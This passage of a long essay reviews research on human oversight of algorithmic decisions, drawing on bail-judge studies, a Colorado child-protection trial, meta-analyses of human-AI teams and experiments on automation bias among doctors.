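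In 2004, the economists Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok showed that, under certain conditions, a set of functions can represent incomplete preferences, with one option preferred to another only when every function in the set agrees. Software can therefore represent a gap in someone's preferences. Wang accepts that recognising hard choices may be a solvable problem and explores a solution that uses an ensemble, or group, of models.

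Large language models need separate treatment, as Wang acknowledges, because they can discuss several objectives and describe a choice as hard. A county could test such a description by slightly improving one option and asking again. If the model immediately switched to the improved option, it had probably been treating the original two options as equal.

Once a hard choice has been recognised, someone still has to make it. Wang doubts that current agents can resolve one through deliberation, because they would have to change their own objectives, and it's unclear whether we should want them to. A person can't always step in either. A self-driving car distributes risk at every moment of a journey and can't keep asking its passengers what to do. People have to settle the weights in advance for decisions that fast, whereas the hotline team has until noon to decide.

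### Rules and their exceptions

Lawyers and philosophers also argue for human judgement from the limits of general rules. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle observed that laws have to be general, but that some matters cannot be put correctly in general terms. When a law gives the wrong result in a case its author didn't foresee, the judge should decide as the lawmaker would have. Aristotle called this equity, and compared it to the lead ruler that builders on Lesbos bent to fit the shape of a stone.

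Equity in this sense assumes that the lawmaker's aims determine an answer. The judge has to work out that answer, and a system that predicted lawmakers' wishes well might do so too. The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought that sometimes nobody has settled the answer. In *The Concept of Law* (1961) he discussed a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers a toy car with an electric motor. The lawmakers wanted a quiet park and may never have considered whether to give up some quiet so that children could enjoy such toys. Hart held that an official has to choose between these interests, and that the choice makes the rule's aim more definite. He used the term "open texture" for the way rules leave such cases unsettled.

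Hart's account gives the clearest reason to think that a preference may not exist until someone decides the case. Even a perfect record of what the people who wrote the park rule wanted would contain nothing about toy cars. But open texture affects only the edges of a rule, and Hart thought most cases were plain. Once an official has decided about toy cars, later officials or a computer can follow that decision.

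In his 1979 paper *Virtue and Reason*, the philosopher John McDowell argued that no set of rules captures what a good person knows about how to act. However carefully someone wrote the rules, following them mechanically would sometimes be plainly wrong. A kind person notices what matters in a situation, a skill learned through upbringing and practice, rather than following hidden rules for kindness.

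If McDowell is right, engineers shouldn't expect to capture good judgement in a list of rules. But current systems learn mostly from examples, which is closer to how he thinks people become good, so his argument gives little reason to think that no system could learn to notice what a good person notices. A stronger objection would be that noticing what matters requires caring about it. Anyone who makes this objection would have to explain why a system that reliably noticed the same things without caring would make worse decisions.

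Reuben Binns argues in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops* (2022) that only human judgement can meaningfully serve individual justice, the idea that an official should assess each case on its own merits, without generalising from earlier cases. His earlier paper, *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019), explains why models do not meet this standard. A model gives the same output to everyone with the same recorded features, because it bases that output on what happened to similar people in the past. Recording more features makes the groups of people who share them smaller, but the model still generalises.

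People generalise too. A supervisor who thinks a caller sounds sincere is relying on memories of other callers, so no human can provide individual justice if it forbids all generalising. A more modest version would require only that the official be willing to consider anything relevant about the person, including facts nobody thought to record and reasons nobody anticipated. The hotline supervisor can do this by listening when the mother explains who the new adult is. A language model might come closer to this than a score with fixed inputs, although it would still depend on patterns in its training data.

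### Does "not coded" mean "uncodifiable"?

Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, apply McDowell's idea to military AI. They argue that people can appreciate and respond to situations in ways that machines cannot, and that these capacities cannot be codified. Their reason is that engineers could otherwise have coded the capacities into the systems, or into other machines that supervise those systems, and probably would have.

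In 1980 the same reasoning would have implied that face recognition could not be codified, but software has since learned to do it. Engineers may fail to code an ability because they lack data or computing power, because it would cost too much, or because nobody has found the right method. Armies may also keep such work secret or decide not to fund it.

The argument therefore supports reading "cannot be encoded" as "not encoded yet". It gives some support to "not encodable at acceptable cost", since rich armies have good reasons to want this ability and still don't have it. It gives almost none to "not encodable in principle". Wood and Rebera also point out that designers can't train a targeting system on every factor that might affect a decision to kill, but nobody trains soldiers on every factor either. Soldiers apply what they have learned to new situations, and the question is how well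 a machine could do the same.

Their case for human judgement doesn't depend entirely on this claim. They also say that people are very good at spotting what matters in a situation, or can learn to be, whatever machines can do. An army choosing its procedures today could accept this without believing that machines will never catch up, but it would still want evidence of how often its own soldiers get such decisions right.

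Wood and Rebera's best example is the "naked soldier". The laws of war generally allow soldiers to attack enemy combatants unless they have surrendered or are out of action through wounds or illness. An enemy soldier who is bathing or enjoying the sunshine is therefore usually a lawful target. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the American philosopher Michael Walzer collected accounts by soldiers who had such a man in their sights and did not want to shoot. A targeting system might correctly identify the man as a combatant but miss what made those soldiers hesitate. Wood and Rebera argue that someone should notice the question of whether to spare him, but they take no position on the answer.

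A vision system can detect that a man is bathing, and an army could require a person to decide such cases. It would be harder to list every sight that might make a soldier hesitate, such as a man laughing at a letter or chasing his hat. A current language model that can interpret images might recognise many of these without a list. But recognising them wouldn't settle what to do. A soldier who spares the man shows mercy to someone who poses no threat at that moment, but the man may kill one of the soldier's friends the next day.

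One of Walzer's accounts comes from the English poet Robert Graves, who served in the First World War. Graves saw a German soldier bathing and disliked the idea of shooting a naked man, so he handed his rifle to the sergeant beside him, who shot the German. The two men had the same information and served in the same army, but whether the German lived depended on which of them held the rifle.

### The case against discretion

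Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein wrote *Noise* (2021) about such differences. They define noise as unwanted variation in judgements that should be the same, and distinguish it from bias, which pushes judgements in one direction. If half the supervisors in a county are too strict and half are too lenient, the county may have no bias on average and still treat many families wrongly.

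Noise can be surprisingly large. Executives at an insurance company expected two underwriters pricing the same case to differ typically by about 10 percent, but when the researchers gave underwriters identical cases, the typical difference was 55 percent. The book also cites a study of American asylum cases randomly assigned to judges, in which one judge admitted 5 percent of applicants and another 88 percent. In child protection, it reports that some case managers are much more likely than others to place children in foster care, and that years later more of the children placed by those managers have had trouble with the law, teenage births and low earnings.

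Noise is a serious objection to leaving the weighing of values to overseers. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein find that much of it arises because people weigh the features of a case differently, not only because some are stricter than others. Similar families may therefore be treated differently depending on how much their supervisor values privacy, even if a defender of discretion would call one supervisor's concern for privacy good judgement. Discretion also lets officials act on prejudice, which is hard to detect when every decision has its own reasons. Binns raises the related problem that people may apply judgement unevenly. If staff look beyond the score only for families who seem sympathetic, only those families get individual justice.

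Explicit weights avoid much of this because a formula always gives the same answer for the same facts. If the county publishes the weights, a parents' group can argue that privacy counts for too little, and an auditor can calculate how many families would have avoided a visit under different weights. Nobody can do that with a supervisor's intuition, because supervisors can give reasons but may not know how much each one influenced them.

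Giving people a score but leaving the decision to them may not make their decisions much more consistent. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed research on AI tools that advise judges and concluded that they have had little or no effect on pretrial and sentencing decisions. If judges mostly decide as they did before, they are probably about as inconsistent as before. A county that wanted consistency might have to make its formula binding, at least for ordinary cases.

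Differences between judgements count as noise only if the judgements ought to be the same. If two options are on a par, one supervisor who investigates and another who closes the call may both have decided acceptably. This might not satisfy the families, who can fairly ask why the county treated them differently. The defence is stronger for private choices, such as whether to become a lawyer or a clarinettist, than for public ones.

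A formula can also be consistently wrong. If its weights undervalue privacy, it will make the same mistake with every family, while a varied group of supervisors will make different ones. Solove and Matsumi (2024) warn that automated decisions often rely too heavily on data that are easy to quantify and leave out the rest, which changes the nature of the decision. They also acknowledge that people often perform badly when they review an algorithm's output, so adding a reviewer may not fix this. Making weights explicit allows people to debate them but doesn't ensure that anyone will. The weights in a self-driving car are explicit, but engineers choose them mainly to make the car drive reliably.

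Organisations can reduce noise without handing decisions to a formula. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein recommend assessing separate parts of a case before forming an overall view, and having group members record their judgements before discussing them. The Colorado team talks until everyone agrees, so an early opinion from a confident member could sway the others. If each member first wrote down a view, the team would see how far apart they were. When the judgements are numbers, averaging also helps. The average of four independent estimates has half the noise of a single one, although it keeps any bias that all four share.

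### Who has the standing to decide

People could object to letting an AI system decide even if it weighed protection against privacy as well as the best supervisor does. A wise neighbour might also judge such cases better than the county's staff, but can't order an investigation. Standing, the right to make a decision for others, comes from law and public authority. Good judgement alone doesn't confer it, and someone who judges badly can still have it.

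When people disagree about values, it matters who has a say. In *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems*, Cheng, Bullock and colleagues (2021) asked 12 people what would make a child-protection tool like Allegheny County's fair. Eight were social work students, most of whom had experience as social workers, and four were parents. The researchers showed them artificial cases based on the county's data and asked about five characteristics: the child's age and sex, the family's race and use of public assistance, and the sex of the alleged abuser. For each characteristic, participants said whether a fair tool would have to meet each of three standards.

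| Standard | What it requires | Share of answers in favour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equalized odds | The tool makes each kind of error equally often in every group | 66.7% |
| Statistical parity | The tool labels the same share of each group high risk | 43.3% |
| Unawareness | The tool does not use the characteristic | 41.7% |

Six participants wanted the tool to ignore race and six did not. One parent feared that using race would let in systemic racism, while one social work student thought a tool could use it to counter existing bias. When the participants compared pairs of individual cases, they rarely all agreed on how the tool should treat them. These disagreements did not clearly divide the social workers from the parents.

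Twelve volunteers, recruited through universities, parent groups and the researchers' own social media, can't represent the families whom child protection investigates. But in the study, informed people still disagreed after more than an hour of careful thought, and more data about the cases might not resolve their disagreement. A designer who averaged their answers or went with the majority would still be deciding whose values count. Mathematicians have also shown that a tool generally can't satisfy all the common standards of fairness at once, so someone has to choose among them.

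Much of this choosing happens before an overseer sees any case. In *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2019) find unsettled questions of value in the design, training and use of AI systems. Drawing on Chang, they treat these questions as a problem of vagueness. An engineer who picks the outcome that a county's system will predict has already answered some of them, usually without public authority to do so.

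Wang describes a better arrangement in research on sharing donated livers. If a liver can travel further, it can go to a sicker patient, but the delay may damage it. The researchers simulated hundreds of possible rules on past American data and recorded how many people would die under each, how much access would vary between regions and how far the organs would travel. They discarded rules that did worse than another on some measure and better on none, and left the choice among the rest to policymakers, who have the standing to decide which trade-off to accept. The chosen rule can then rank patients automatically.

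A county's elected council could do something similar by hearing from families and staff, then setting a range of acceptable weights in public. The system would recommend an action where every weight in the range favoured it, and the hotline team would decide the other cases and record its reasons. The team would also need the power to override the system's recommendations in light of information the scores didn't reflect, such as the arrival of the new adult. Over time the council could use the team's reasons to narrow the range. Until it did, the outcome for families in the hardest cases would still depend partly on which team they got.

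## Whether human overrides make decisions better

A person who overrides a system may have private information, skill or a good reason to care about privacy, and the override may still leave people worse off. To find out whether it did, a researcher has to compare what happened after the override with what would have happened if the person had followed the system. Part of that comparison is usually missing because the decision determines which outcomes anyone sees, which statisticians call the selective labels problem. For example, nobody learns whether a defendant jailed before trial would have come back to court, or what an investigator would have found if a hotline team had not closed a call.

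### Comparing a judge with an algorithm

Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants and jails the rest until trial. An algorithm has scored all 100 on their risk of misconduct, which means missing a court date or being arrested again before the case ends. If the algorithm released the 80 people with the lowest scores, it would release 70 of the people the judge released and ten the judge jailed.

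| Who would release them | Defendants | Misconduct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both the judge and the algorithm | 70 | 7 |
| Only the judge | 10 | 3 |
| Only the algorithm | 10 | Unknown, because the judge jailed them |
| Neither | 10 | Unknown, but irrelevant to the comparison |

Ten of the 80 defendants the judge released committed misconduct, a rate of 12.5 percent. The algorithm would have released ten defendants whom the judge detained. Its rate would have been 8.75 percent if none of those ten had committed misconduct, and 21.25 percent if all of them had. The judge's overrides reduced misconduct if more than three of the ten would have committed it, and increased misconduct if fewer than three would have.

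The comparison is fair only if the judge and the algorithm release the same number of people. If the judge released 80 and the algorithm's designers had recommended releasing 90, the judge might have had less misconduct simply by jailing more people, without choosing better. So the researcher moves the algorithm's cut-off until it also releases 80. A judge who wants to release fewer people than the designers did, but ranks defendants exactly as the algorithm does, will then have the same misconduct rate as the algorithm, so any remaining difference comes from disagreement about who is risky.

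Other judges' records can help us estimate how many of the jailed defendants would have committed misconduct. Many courts assign cases to whoever is on duty, so different judges see similar defendants, and some judges release nearly everyone with a low score. Suppose that, among defendants the algorithm would release, judges who release 80, 90 and 95 percent see misconduct rates of 9, 9.5 and 9.75 percent. Extending that trend to a judge who releases all of them gives a rate of 10 percent, or 8 of our judge's 80 low-score defendants. Seven of those eight are among the 70 our judge released, so only one of the ten people the judge jailed against the algorithm's advice would have committed misconduct, compared with three of the ten the judge released instead. The overrides raised the misconduct rate from 10 to 12.5 percent.

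### Sixty-two bail judges

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2025) used this method to study bail judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. A 2023 working paper by the same researchers gives more detail and has the same main results. The data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. For each case, the judge saw a recommendation to release or detain and two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. Judges overrode 12 percent of the recommendations to release and 54 percent of the recommendations to detain.

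On average, the overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent, compared with letting the algorithm release the same share of defendants. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm and the other 10 percent did better. Nearly 70 percent did no better than chance, meaning that they could have had less misconduct by releasing the same number of people by lottery.

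The standard error on the 2.4 points is 0.5, so there is little doubt that overrides did harm on average. The "nearly 70 percent" is less certain. Its standard error is 14 points, and two standard errors either side gives a range from about 41 to 97 percent. The same calculation for the 90 percent gives a range from about 78 to 100 percent of the city's judges. The evidence that most judges did worse than the algorithm is therefore much stronger than the evidence that some did better.

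The differences between judges seem to be real, because they persisted over time in a way that luck would not. The researchers split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half. When a judge's earlier cases predicted one extra point of misconduct relative to the algorithm, the later cases had about 0.7 extra points.

Among the people the judges released, 15.9 percent committed misconduct, but the researchers estimate that the rate would have been only 14.7 percent if the judges had released everyone. The judges were therefore jailing people who were, on average, less risky than those they released. Releasing everyone would still have led to more misconduct in total. The judges released 83 percent of defendants, so about 13 in every 100 defendants committed misconduct, compared with nearly 15 if all 100 had been released. Jailing the other 17 prevented about two people from committing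 misconduct.

### What set the better judges apart

Angelova and colleagues divided the judges into a small group who probably beat the algorithm, or at least might have, and a larger group who very probably did not. The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and did not differ detectably in experience, sex, race, political party or legal training. The only detectable difference was that former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group. However, the researchers tested several characteristics, and one could easily stand out by chance.

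Both groups also used the algorithm's inputs in nearly the same way. The researchers trained a separate model for each group to predict its decisions from those inputs, and estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the judges had always followed the model's predictions. The two models performed almost identically. But the better judges did better than their model, while the worse judges did worse than theirs. The difference between the groups therefore probably came from something the algorithm did not have.

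All the judges received a report with facts that the algorithm ignored, such as the details of the charge, whether the defendant had a telephone, and any warning from the court officer who prepared the case. The worse judges were less willing than the better ones to release people who had no telephone or lived in another state, although neither fact predicted misconduct well. They were also more willing to release people whose reports contained warnings that did predict misconduct.

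The worse judges also reacted to events unrelated to the defendant in front of them. After hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, usually granted by another judge, they released 5.6 percentage points fewer of their other defendants over their next four shifts. The better judges showed no detectable change. In a survey, the worse judges said they gave more weight to demographic factors such as race, while the better judges said they put more emphasis on mental health, drug use and what the defendant could afford to pay.

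The better judges may have influenced what defendants did after release as well as predicting it. They were 13 points more likely to put a defendant under supervision and 9 points more likely to set conditions about drugs or alcohol, while the worse judges relied more on cash bail. If supervision or treatment keeps people out of trouble, these measures explain part of the better judges' advantage. An algorithm that only sorts people into "release" and "detain" can't impose them, however accurate it is.

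### Judging the judges on misconduct alone

A judge who accepts some misconduct to serve another aim is wrong by the study's measure, which is the omitted-payoff bias that Kleinberg and colleagues warned about. But judges in this city can hardly defend a decision by citing another aim, because the law allows them to consider only the risk of misconduct.

Judges might care more about some kinds of misconduct than others, so Angelova and colleagues repeated the analysis counting only missed court dates, only new arrests and only arrests for violent crimes. The results were similar. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its estimated cost to society, 91 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm. Concern for racial fairness didn't explain the result either. About a third of the judges had smaller racial gaps than the algorithm among defendants equally likely to commit misconduct,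 but judges who were more accurate also tended to be fairer.

These checks make it unlikely that the judges were successfully pursuing some other lawful aim. But misconduct is still an imperfect measure, because new arrests depend partly on where the police patrol. A defendant from a heavily policed street can look riskier than someone who behaves the same way elsewhere. The result is also hard to apply to decisions with several legitimate aims, such as sentencing, where a judge may consider punishment as well as risk.

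### A trial in child protection

Child protection has broader aims than bail, and the Colorado trial produced a more encouraging result. For 17 months from November 2020, Grimon and Mills randomly assigned which families' scores from the tool the teams could see. A family kept its assignment if someone reported it again. The sample was 4,681 children. Teams wrote the score in their notes in at least 73 percent of the decisions where it was available, and may have looked at it more often.

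The researchers measured harm with statewide hospital records, which neither the teams nor the tool's designers had. Children in the group with the tool had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injuries, roughly 13 per 100 children compared with 17. If the tool did nothing, a difference that large would occur by chance about 7 times in 100, so relying on this figure alone would be risky. An index that combined injuries with five other kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment also fell, by 0.05 standard deviations, which would occur by chance slightly less than 5 times in 100. Grimon and Mills chose the six measures before the trial but not how to combine them, though most other ways of doing so gave similar results.

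Teams with the tool didn't investigate more families or follow the scores mechanically. Children with high scores were hardly more likely to be investigated than children with low ones, whether or not the team could see the score. But teams chose different children to investigate when they had the tool. Children whose calls they closed suffered less harm afterwards, and investigators found injuries in about 11 percent of the children they visited, up from 6 percent without the tool.

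The teams' notes suggest how the score could improve decisions without moving them towards the children who scored highest. With the tool, the teams more often mentioned siblings and custody, and for children with middling or high scores they more often used words such as "new" and "prior". The tool had already summarised the family's history, so the teams may have focused more on what had changed. In the hotline case, a team that starts from a score of 4 and asks what is different this week would quickly get to the new adult. Most of the benefit came in difficult cases, such as those where the teams expressed uncertainty in their notes.

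The tool also seems to have corrected some of the teams' judgements. Teams without it investigated Black children with below-average scores far more often than other children with similar scores, but this difference largely disappeared when teams had the tool. Only 170 children in the sample were Black, so the size of this change is very uncertain.

### What the score would have done alone

The trial shows that a team with the tool did better than a team without it, but not whether the team with the tool did better than the tool alone would have. The law sometimes requires an investigation whatever the score, so the county could not base every decision on the score alone, and the trial had no group of families whose cases were decided that way.

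Grimon and Mills estimated what each child's outcome would have been under a rule of investigating the 30 percent of children with the highest scores, about the same share as the teams investigated. They applied this rule to the children whose teams had no access to the tool.

| Team's decision | Rule's decision | Child's outcome under the rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Investigate | Investigate | Known from the records |
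| Close | Close | Known from the records |
| Investigate | Close | Assumed to be no worse than it was with a visit |
| Close | Investigate | Assumed to be better by a chosen amount |

The assumption in the third row favours the rule, because it treats every visit the rule would have cancelled as useless. For the fourth row, the researchers tried a range of values for the benefit of a visit. The result is a best case for the score, so if teams with the tool did better than that, they almost certainly did better than the score would have done in practice.

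People using the tool did slightly better than the score alone for any benefit from a visit that seems realistic, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Grimon and Mills conclude that people and the tool together would outperform automation. Their evidence on child harm supports a weaker conclusion, that the two perform similarly and the score alone is unlikely to be much better. The method also assumes that a visit helps every child by the same amount, until no harm is left to prevent. If visits help high-scoring children much more than others, the score alone could do better than estimated.

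A related check also supports the teams. When they worked without the tool, children who scored 20 but whose calls they closed went on to suffer far more harm than average, so requiring teams to investigate every child who scored 20 might have helped. When teams could see the score, the children with a 20 whose calls they closed suffered only slightly more harm than average. The teams had apparently already found most of the children that such a rule would have caught.

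The estimates of who would get a visit need far fewer assumptions, because they only require sorting children by score and counting them. Following the rule would have led to investigations of more Hispanic and low-income children than the teams investigated, with no sign that these children would have been safer.

The score was also a weak benchmark for the teams. It summarised a family's past but included no information from the call, and its designers never intended it to make the decision. The trial therefore provides little evidence of how the teams would compare with a system that used the caller's allegation.

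### One judge, with and without a recommendation

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner, Imai and colleagues, 2025) offers a more general way to compare a human alone, a human with AI and an AI alone, by counting two kinds of mistake. In bail decisions, one mistake is to release someone who is then arrested for a new crime. The other is to demand cash bail from someone who would have stayed out of trouble without it.

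Nobody can count unnecessary demands for bail directly, because once a judge demands bail, we can't observe whether the person would have stayed out of trouble if released without it. But if a court shows the recommendation in randomly chosen cases, a researcher can work out how the number changes. Suppose that without the recommendation, a judge releases 58 people out of 100 who then stay out of trouble, and with it, 61 out of another 100. Because the court assigned cases at random, each hundred should contain about the same number of people who would stay out of trouble if released. The judge released three more of them with the recommendation, so about three fewer must have faced unnecessary bail, and the researcher can work this out without knowing how many did in total.

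For an AI deciding alone, the method gives only a range of possible results. If the AI would have released someone from whom the judge demanded bail, the outcome of that release is unknown, so the researchers calculate the best and worst possibilities. The range is narrow when the judge and the AI usually agree.

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to 1,891 cases from a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge saw recommendations from a tool called the Public Safety Assessment in about half of the cases. The data were interim and covered roughly 40 percent of the trial's cases. When the judge didn't see the recommendations, the judge's decisions differed from them in slightly more than 30 percent of cases. Seeing them raised agreement by about 6 percentage points but didn't detectably reduce the judge's mistakes.

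The tool alone would have demanded unnecessary bail more often than the judge did. Whether that makes it worse depends on how bad one considers each mistake. The judge was clearly better if demanding unnecessary bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as releasing someone who is then arrested. If the two mistakes are considered equally bad, the comparison was inconclusive. The researchers also gave the same inputs to Llama 3, an open language model that is now old, and it too was harsher than the judge.

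This result may not contradict what Angelova and colleagues found, because the two studies asked different questions. Angelova and colleagues adjusted the algorithm's cut-off to match each judge's release rate, whereas Ben-Michael and colleagues used the tool's recommendations unchanged, and those were stricter than the judge's decisions. Some of the unnecessary bail may therefore come from the county's choice of cut-off, and a more lenient cut-off using the same scores might have done as well as the judge. In addition, as Grimon and Mills point out, an earlier analysis of the Dane County trial evaluated only one judge, who may simply have been a good one.

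### Averages across many experiments

A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments, from 2020 to 2023, in which people worked with AI systems. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that people with AI in these experiments did, on average, 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI.

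Those experiments mostly used older kinds of AI. An update from October 2026, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), finds much the same pattern in a far larger collection. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53, but fell short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35. The margin of error for that shortfall runs from 0.18 to 0.52, which includes the earlier estimate of 0.23, so it is not clear that the shortfall has grown. Only 171 of the 1,955 results could be used to calculate it, because most experiments did not measure how the AI performed alone. An organisation that reads only the other studies will learn that AI helps its staff, but not whether adding staff improves on the AI's performance alone.

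The results behind these averages vary widely. According to the summary in *Confirmation bias* (2025), Vaccaro and colleagues found losses in decision-making tasks and gains in content-creation tasks. When people alone were better than the AI, the two together usually did better than either, but when the AI was better, adding a person usually made the result worse.

Suppose a system answers yes-or-no questions and is right with probability *a*. A person who reviews its answers corrects a share *c* of the wrong ones and mistakenly overturns a share *f* of the right ones. The review improves accuracy only if *c*(1 − *a*) is greater than *f* × *a*. If the system is right 80 percent of the time and the reviewer catches half of its mistakes, the reviewer can overturn up to 12.5 percent of the correct answers before the review lowers accuracy. If the system is right 98 percent of the time, the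 same reviewer can overturn only about 1 percent of them. A reviewer who once improved accuracy can therefore start to lower it when the system improves, even if the reviewer has not changed.

People may also make worse decisions by overriding a good system's advice too often. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes a 2024 experiment by Goh and colleagues in which doctors diagnosed cases. Doctors with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76 percent, only slightly above the 74 percent of those without it, while GPT-4 alone had a median of 92 percent. Current models are considerably stronger, so overriding them on tasks of this kind now needs a better justification than it did then.

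### Why the results differ

The most obvious difference between the Colorado teams and the bail judges is how much information they had that their tools lacked. The teams knew what the caller had just alleged, while the tool had only data about the past. The judges had a few extra lines in a report. They usually decided before the hearing, which rarely lasted five minutes, and typically asked the defendant no questions. Grimon and Mills suggest that keeping some information for the workers may have been essential, and that giving a tool more data does not always help when people make the final decision. This is a reasonable warning about design, but if a tool with the extra data would make better decisions than the team, withholding the data would protect the team's role and leave children worse off.

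Extra information is not enough, because a person has to recognise which of the extra facts matter, and many people apparently can't. The better and worse bail judges received the same reports, and emergency-room doctors knew things their risk score lacked but didn't make better admission decisions overall. Angelova and colleagues also cite hiring research in which the managers who most often overrode recommendations ended up with worse employees.

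The studies also differ in how closely the system's objective matched the outcome researchers measured. The bail algorithm predicted misconduct, which was also the researchers' measure. The Colorado tool predicted removal into foster care, but the researchers measured hospital visits. The Colorado teams could consider whether an investigator's visit would help, which is a different question from how much danger a child is in. For example, an investigator may already have visited a child with a very high score last month, and another visit might add little. People have more room to improve on a system when the outcome it predicts differs from the one people care about. This seems to me at least as important as the exclusive information, although the two are hard to separate with only a few studies.

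The evidence that group discussion helps is weaker. The Colorado teams talked until they agreed, whereas each judge decided alone, and Grimon and Mills think the discussion may have helped. They found some signs that larger teams treated different groups of children more equally when they had the tool, but couldn't tell whether larger teams prevented more harm. The county also did not assign team sizes at random. Teams without the tool held discussions too, so discussion alone can't explain why teams with the tool did better, though it could have helped them use the score well.

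The Colorado workers also knew the tool's inputs, and their training included examples of when a score should not settle a case. But the bail judges were trained in their scoring system too, and each report listed all the factors behind the scores. Most of the judges still did worse than the algorithm. Knowing a tool's inputs may be necessary for a good override, since otherwise people count the same fact twice, but it wasn't enough for most of these judges.

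A lack of feedback might explain why experienced judges were no better than new ones. When a released defendant was arrested again, the case usually went to a different judge, so judges rarely saw the results of their own decisions. They did see other judges' worst cases, which frightened some of them into jailing low-risk people. The Colorado teams also had little feedback about hospital visits, so a lack of feedback can't explain the difference between the two places, but more feedback might improve decisions in both.

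Public pressure does not replace feedback. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote, then returned to their usual rate, while defendants' misconduct hardly changed. The judges may have been protecting themselves, since, as Albright argues, following a recommendation can reduce the consequences of a mistake for the judge.

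Neither the bail study nor the Colorado trial varied these conditions one at a time. A county could do so by randomly assigning teams to see either a score that accounts for the caller's allegation or one that does not. It could also send some teams regular reports of what happened to the children whose calls they closed. If it had more borderline calls than it could investigate, it could choose which ones to investigate by lottery. The lottery would show what happens to similar children with and without a visit, which ordinary case data cannot.

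Until it has such results, a county might want to let only its best people override the score, but it would have difficulty identifying them. Angelova and colleagues suggest constraining the least skilled decision-makers if training does not improve them. With an average of about 600 cases per judge, however, they could estimate what share of judges beat the algorithm but could not reliably tell which ones did. A hotline supervisor who overrides a score a few times a month might not make enough overrides in a whole career for anyone to tell whether they helped.

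## What stops an overseer from using judgement

A hotline supervisor may be able to see that a score is out of date and still let it through. Sterz and colleagues list four conditions a person must meet to oversee a system effectively. The person needs causal power, which means being able to change what the system does or its effects. They need epistemic access, which means knowing enough about the situation to recognise a risk and how to reduce it. They need self-control, the ability to choose an action and carry it out, which an exhausted or distracted person may lack. They also need fitting intentions, which means wanting to do the job properly.

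An overseer has to meet all of the conditions. A supervisor who knows about the new adult, is wide awake and wants to protect the child can do little if the county has no way to send anyone. Sterz and colleagues warn about "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work or an objection that nobody will consider. An unattractive option still counts, so a supervisor who could send an investigator only by postponing another visit has causal power.

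The four conditions indicate where oversight may fail, but not how often it does or what prevents failure. Researchers have measured some of these failures, mostly in medicine and aviation, and have tested a few remedies.

### Following a wrong output

Automation bias can make people act on a wrong recommendation, or fail to act because the system raised no alarm. The hotline team is more at risk of failing to act, since a score of 4 has much the same effect as no alarm.

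Sterz and colleagues point out that when a system is reliable, it is rational for people to turn their attention to other tasks. But if nothing goes wrong for a long time, they may stop checking altogether, which psychologists call "learned carelessness".

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The suggestions were simulated. The first ten were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

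| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists lost almost half their accuracy. A hospital presumably wouldn't keep a system that was wrong in three cases out of ten, so the experiment doesn't show how many mistakes automation bias causes in practice. A more reliable system would give doctors fewer wrong suggestions to follow, but might also make them less likely to question each one.

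Automation bias also has to be weighed against the mistakes a system prevents. In *Large language model assistance for report-based carotid plaque AHA classification*, junior doctors used a language model to help classify deposits in neck arteries. With its help, they made their most common mistake 21 times instead of 88, but 33 of their 800 readings, about 4 percent, went from right to wrong. On these figures, the model probably prevented more mistakes than it caused.

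### Forty-eight doctors and a failing system

A system that doctors have learned to trust may also deteriorate. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether doctors would notice. They asked 48 participants, 18 of them final-year medical students, to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with a recommendation from an AI system for each. The researchers told everyone that the system had been 96 percent accurate in validation, then lowered its accuracy in steps, from 90 percent in the first ten recordings to 60 percent in the next ten, 50 percent in the third set and zero in the last. In the last set, the on-screen picture of the sound also came from a different recording.

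The doctors' accuracy fell from 81 percent in the first set to 58 percent in the last. Afterwards only six of the 48 mentioned that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed.

Half of the participants had to classify each recording before they saw the AI's recommendation, and could then change their answer. In the last set, the doctors who judged first were right only 52 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for those who saw the recommendation first. The researchers had expected judging first to protect the doctors. Many designers recommend it because people who see an answer first may not move far enough from it.

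The doctors who judged each case before seeing the AI's recommendation did not become detectably less accurate in their first answers over the experiment. In the last set, where every recommendation was wrong, doctors who changed an answer to match the AI always gave up a correct one. Their confidence in their own first answers fell sooner than their trust in the AI did. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96 percent made the doctors doubt themselves instead of the system.

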